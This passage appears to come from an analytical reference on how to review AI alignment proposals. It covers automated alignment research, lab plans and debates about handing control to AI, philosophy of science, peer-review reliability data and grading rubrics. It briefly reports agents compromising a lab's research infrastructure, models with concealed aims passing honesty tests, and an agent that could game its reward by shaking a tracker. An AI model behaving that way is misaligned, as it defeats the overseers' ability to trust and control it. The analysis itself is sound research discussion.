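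In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went on to study ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Their agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, and tried to improve its safety scores without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers produced methods that did worse, though they had at most eight hours each, which is a short time for research. The result still shows that agents can find methods to reduce failures that benchmarks already measure.

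Chen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, since a benchmark shows whether a method works without anyone having to persuade a reviewer. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly distinguishes common failures that benchmarks can quantify from the success of alignment research, which it calls enormously challenging to measure. Anthropic also acknowledges that the evaluations are only proxies and that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

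Both experiments have clear answers to the four questions. But they don't address the judgment a safety assessment needs, because a model with concealed aims could also score very well on honesty. People, or an AI they trust, would still have to decide how much to infer about such a model from its scores.

### What the companies have specified

AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes OpenAI's 2023 plan to carry out this idea within four years. A team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, now sets a broader goal for March 2028: an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision and could also do alignment research.

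OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied by the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

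These figures are about AI research in general. They probably describe crisp tasks better than fuzzy ones, because the success rates OpenAI published in September left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning was also a minimal part of the agents' work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, adds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. Agents are clearly taking over a good deal of research, but these percentages don't show how well they would judge whether a new model is safe.

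OpenAI does answer some of the four questions. People set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. The company says it will slow or stop developing a system that it can't sufficiently safeguard. It did so in July 2026, when it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power used for training experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A reviewer should therefore ask what a promised pause would cover, since stopping work on one model may mostly speed up work on others.

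OpenAI has not explained how people would check alignment research that they can't evaluate themselves. It admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself without human help and stays aligned. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a similar admission about his own company, writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

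Critics have drawn harsher conclusions. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that automating AI development will necessarily reduce human oversight, until people do little more than read reports of experiments that AI systems have run. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers that Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but such a plan does require enough time for the research, and Carlsmith also warned that automated research could fail simply because developers didn't allow enough time for it.

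Mowshowitz (2026) makes the broadest criticism in *Being Against Handoverism*. "Handoverism" is the view that people should eventually let AI take charge. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know the public doesn't want this but have no better plan, a position he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan." In his view, they instead make statements that win approval without proposing anything, and talk of doing something democratic.

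The companies' leaders deny that they intend a handover. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at rival companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that people should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei rejected that description, and Leike has also disavowed handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers the description a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, however, found Amodei's denial consistent with his public statements and called the original report's framing uncharitable.

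Calling "People should stay in control of AI" an applause light is only partly fair, because some people oppose the idea. Williams cites an estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover of control to AI, so a company that rejects one is taking a side in a real disagreement. But it has only chosen a goal, and it still has to explain how people would stay in control of research they can no longer follow.

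In Mowshowitz's account, Boaz Barak of OpenAI would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type but sees in it only gradual improvements to existing methods and hope. That undersells the post, because Barak says his approach requires a limit on how fast AI progresses, which is a condition that could fail. He thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce the limit, so his plan is missing that step. Mowshowitz's own alternative, not building superintelligent AI, has a similar gap, since someone would have to stop every developer who wanted to go ahead.

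## Reviewers' errors and how to grade a proposal

A reviewer can pass a proposal that contains no mechanism, or reject an early idea because nobody has found its mechanism yet. How much each error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a funder can give £50,000 to each of ten early ideas, and each has a 5% chance of leading to a result worth £2 million. Each grant is worth £100,000 on average, so the funder should fund all ten even though most will probably fail. A company deciding whether to release a powerful model can't reason this way, because a safety plan with a 5% chance of working is almost no protection.

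### Lakatos on young research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970) that critics should judge a series of theories over time. A research programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members won't give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. It also has a *protective belt* of other assumptions, such as the number of planets, which they change when a prediction fails.

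Members of a research programme also need a plan for improving their early models. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. He knew the sun could not be fixed, because by his third law the planet also pulls on it. He then let both bodies move, added more planets and replaced the points with spheres. A critic who rejected the first model as inaccurate would have told him nothing new. Lakatos therefore wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to produce successful predictions.

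Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if its revisions only explain away failures. Thornley's work on shutdown has been modestly progressive, because later experiments on language models partly confirmed a prediction he derived. Hibbard's reply that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation was a degenerating move, because it answered the objection without predicting anything.

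Lakatos set no time limit, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, nobody can use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up. Lakatos accepted that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record, though he thought journals and funders could reasonably turn them away. A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by asking the proposers to name a deadline before they know how the work will go.

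### The gene before DNA

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately offered no hypothesis about what genes were made of. On its own, "this fly has white eyes because it has a gene for white eyes" explains as little as "opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue."

Geneticists gave the word "gene" content by working out rules for how genes behave. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory, assumed that genes lie in a line along a chromosome and that the further apart two genes are, the more often they separate in inheritance. In his fruit flies, the genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated about 30% of the time, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings about 3% of the time. The genes for white eyes and miniature wings should then separate about 33% or 27% of the time, depending on the order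 of the three. They actually separated about 34% of the time, which put vermilion in the middle, and every gene added later had to fit on the same map.

Morgan said in his Nobel lecture that it made no difference to such experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. Geneticists still had a good idea of what they were looking for. In 1922 Hermann Muller pointed out that genetic material must be able to copy itself and, if it changes, to copy the change. When James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists could see how DNA could be copied, since each strand determines its partner.

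The embryologist Hans Driesch used a placeholder that did not lead to an explanation. He separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete small larva. He attributed this to "entelechy", a non-physical agent that directs development. Entelechy had no location or quantity and followed no stated rule, so nobody could map it or recognise a material that did its job.

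### Productive mistakes

Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) defends imperfect ideas in alignment. Shimi would not bet on any current proposal but thinks the field is making progress, because research usually advances by building on ideas that look unpromising. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. Complexity theorists have learned more by studying why some problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions.

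These examples come from ideas that survived, and history records far fewer of the unpromising ideas that stayed unpromising. Copernicus also gave astronomers planetary positions they could compare with the sky. A mistake can be productive only if somebody can find it, and nobody can find a mistake in "the model will be honest". Marks's continuous reporter in the ELK contest was a productive mistake because its failure showed that the idea needed a measure of closeness based on meaning.

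A placeholder is therefore useful only if the proposer specifies what the missing part receives, what it must produce, and how to recognise success. The Alignment Research Center has specified most of this for its mechanistic estimators but not for mechanistic anomaly detection, where "an unusual reason" still has no definition.

A researcher who liked Shimi's argument distinguished between claiming to have an insight that could plausibly solve alignment and claiming only to have found the best direction available. A sketch may justify the modest claim but not the ambitious one, so a reviewer should ask which one the author is making.

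### How far reviewers agree

Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from machine learning conferences, where they judge finished papers. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

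| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

If each committee in 2021 had accepted papers independently at random with a probability of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but about half of the accepted papers got in partly by luck. Agreement was worse for the top papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

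Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews, they said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way, stood by the original decision in 45%, and said that the other committee was right in 7%. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or another serious flaw that the other had missed.

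Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Higher scores were associated with slightly more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers recognise weak papers better than strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of merit, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

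Agreement may have fallen since. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a model to five years of ratings from ICLR, another large conference, and simulated repeating the review with new reviewers. The second review accepted 56% of the papers accepted in the first for 2023 and 47% for 2027, compared with the 32% expected from random selection.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers conferred. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated the same kinds of score changes without giving the simulated reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies can correct a reviewer's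 mistake, but at NeurIPS in 2021 the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during discussion. Reviewers should therefore write down their own judgments before they talk to each other.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual criticisms in the 2021 reviews. It estimates that one reviewer raises about 6.4% of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would eventually raise, so three reviewers raise at most about 19% on average. Many of those issues are presumably minor, but one reviewer's failure to find a fault is still weak evidence that there is none. A language model judged that the reviewed papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the criticisms that could be checked against them. It used the final versions, in which authors may have fixed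 some of the faults that reviewers had pointed out.

The judges of the ELK contest, who reviewed actual alignment proposals, also admitted to applying inconsistent standards.

### Checklists and how authors satisfy them

A shared checklist makes reviewers more consistent because they all look for the same things, but it also leads them all to miss the same things. If *v* is the variance of one reviewer's score and *b* is the bias that all the reviewers share, the average squared error of *n* reviewers is

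*v*/*n* + *b*².

Liu and colleagues tested a 100-item checklist with simulated reviewers. "Error" here means distance from the average opinion of many reviewers without a checklist, which could itself be wrong. Their figures imply that *n* reviewers have an error of about 0.82/*n* without the checklist and 0.15/*n* + 0.06 with it. For four reviewers, the checklist halves the error, from about 0.21 to 0.10. Beyond about ten reviewers, it increases the error, because adding reviewers never removes the 0.06. In a study with 20 people, the checklist reduced the share of paper pairs ranked in the wrong order from 48% to 22%.

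Authors submitting to EMNLP, a conference on language processing, must also fill in a checklist about limitations, risks and experimental details. They must point to a section of the paper for each "Yes" and usually give a reason for each "No". In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers from 2025. They classed 44.9% of the reasons for "No" as inadequate because they were brief or empty, and 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers. They also cite an earlier study in which some authors gave the same answer to every question, and papers with more "Yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers may simply earn more "Yes" answers, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to answer "Yes" whether or not it is true.

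An alignment team asked whether its proposal describes a mechanism could answer "Yes, see Section 4" when Section 4 contains only the claim that an alignment layer ensures safe behaviour. A reviewer can make this harder by asking the team to explain the mechanism, for example with "What does the alignment layer receive, and what does it change?"

Automated reviewers have this problem too. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, gave NeurIPS authors a language model that commented on their checklist answers. Most authors who responded to a survey found it useful. When authors changed a justification before resubmitting, the new version was more than twice as long over half the time. In a separate test, having another model rewrite the justifications raised their scores on nearly every question, although the papers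 had not changed. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, similarly found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after purely stylistic rewriting. The AI reviewers' scores also agreed with each other much more than with human scores, so unanimity among AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The ECAISA rubric

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a scoring system for alignment research called ECAISA, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment. It has eight principles:

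- *Transparency:* authors release their code, data and evaluation methods, or explain what they are withholding and why.
- *Full reporting:* they include failures, funding and conflicts of interest.
- *Proportionate claims:* the strength of each claim matches the evidence.
- *Independent verification:* another team checks the central claim.
- *Stewardship:* code and data stay available in identifiable versions.
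- *Red-teaming:* testers make structured attempts to cause failures.
- *Uncertainty accounting:* authors list their assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures.
- *Decision relevance:* they state what the result does and doesn't imply for people who might rely on it.

A paper scores 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it meets the stated threshold. For example, strong checks by the authors' own team earn a 1 for independent verification, while replication by another team earns a 2. Reviewers who are unsure between two scores give the lower one.

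The requirements grow with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, keep a simple record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims that would justify deploying a system must normally satisfy all eight principles. This gives new ideas the leniency Lakatos wanted without letting anyone use them as evidence of safety.

Navaie reports that two coders reached a weighted Cohen's kappa of κ = 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

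κ = 1 − *D*/*D*₀,

where *D* is the average squared difference between the coders' scores and *D*₀ is the average difference if their scores were paired at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders scored three papers on eight principles and gave the same score in 20 of the 24 cases. If they differed by one point in the other four, *D* was 4/24 ≈ 0.17, and κ = 0.79 implies that *D*₀ was about 0.8.

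Three papers are far too few to establish reliability, as Navaie acknowledges, and the coding was done in-house. All eight papers in the wider audit also scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty accounting. When every paper gets the same score on a principle, coders can agree, and so raise κ, without being able to tell a better paper from a worse one. The eighth principle is also inconsistent, appearing as "decision relevance" in the scoring guide but as "epistemic hygiene" (routines for exposing bias and separating speculation from fact) in the original list of duties.

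Navaie recommends seven measures to discourage box-ticking, including random audits and a lottery that selects important safety claims for independent verification. Nobody has yet tested whether these measures work or whether papers with higher scores are more reliable.

ECAISA also has no principle about mechanisms. A team could release its code, report its failures and invite outside testers, yet have no explanation of why its training should make a model honest. The rubric helps reviewers judge the evidence for a proposal, but they have to check separately that the proposal says how safety would come about.

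### A journal for alignment

*An Alignment Journal* announces a journal with paid, credited reviewers who would also write abstracts of the papers they review. The journal will initially favour conceptual and theoretical work, and *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies* prioritises scientific understanding over higher benchmark scores. Eight senior editors will decide on standards, borderline cases and appeals, according to *The Alignment Journal Organization Personnel and Scope*.

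*An Alignment Journal* also describes plans to use language models to check reviewers' comments against the paper. This could catch criticisms that the paper already answers, but not flaws that every reviewer missed. In a discussion of the journal's scope, the physicist Jess Riedel proposed asking whether reviewers could improve a given kind of work, and worried that appearing even slightly soft could hurt a new journal. Editors who share that worry may be tempted to favor papers that look rigorous, and mathiness can make a paper look rigorous when it isn't.

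### A graded verdict

The following scale is this reference's own summary, and nobody has measured how consistently reviewers would apply it.

| Grade | Example | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal only:** the proposal names a desirable property | Hinton's maternal instincts | A definition in observable terms, a target, and something the proposal rules out |
| **Testable property:** people could check whether a system has it, but nothing would produce it | The 2015 requirements for a shutdown button, without a design | A process that might produce the property, or a proof that the requirements conflict |
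| **Mechanism with unfilled steps:** some steps are clear and others are placeholders | LeCun's architecture, which has no formula for the pain cost | What each missing part receives and produces, how to recognise a success, and a date for reviewing progress |
| **Implementable mechanism:** an engineer could build it now | An agent rewarded for its user's recorded steps and sleep | The assumptions it depends on, a search for counterexamples, and the smallest experiment that could refute it |
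| **Tested mechanism:** somebody has built it and measured the result | MONA, in small environments | Evidence that the measure tracks the property, replication by another team, and a reason to expect the result to hold in more capable systems |

A high grade means the proposal gives reviewers more to evaluate, not that it is safer. The step-counting agent ranks above LeCun's architecture, even though a capable version of that agent could earn its reward by shaking the tracker. Five grades are also too few to rank a large pool of proposals, since many would tie.

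Different parts of a plan may deserve different grades. The Alignment Research Center has tested its estimators on random networks but has not yet worked out how to extend them to trained networks. If the whole plan is used to argue that a system is safe, the plan should get the grade of the weakest part that the argument needs.

Two reviewers should grade a proposal separately, each quoting the sentence that decided their grade. If one chose "implementable mechanism" and the other "mechanism with unfilled steps", they can compare the sentences to find the step they read differently.

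A funder can reasonably support a proposal with unfilled steps for a limited time, but a company deciding whether to release a model should give those steps no weight. When the grant comes up for renewal, the reviewer should compare the new proposal with the old one. If the researchers have filled a gap, or shown that it can't be filled, they have made progress. If they have only renamed it, the reviewer should lower the grade or end the funding.
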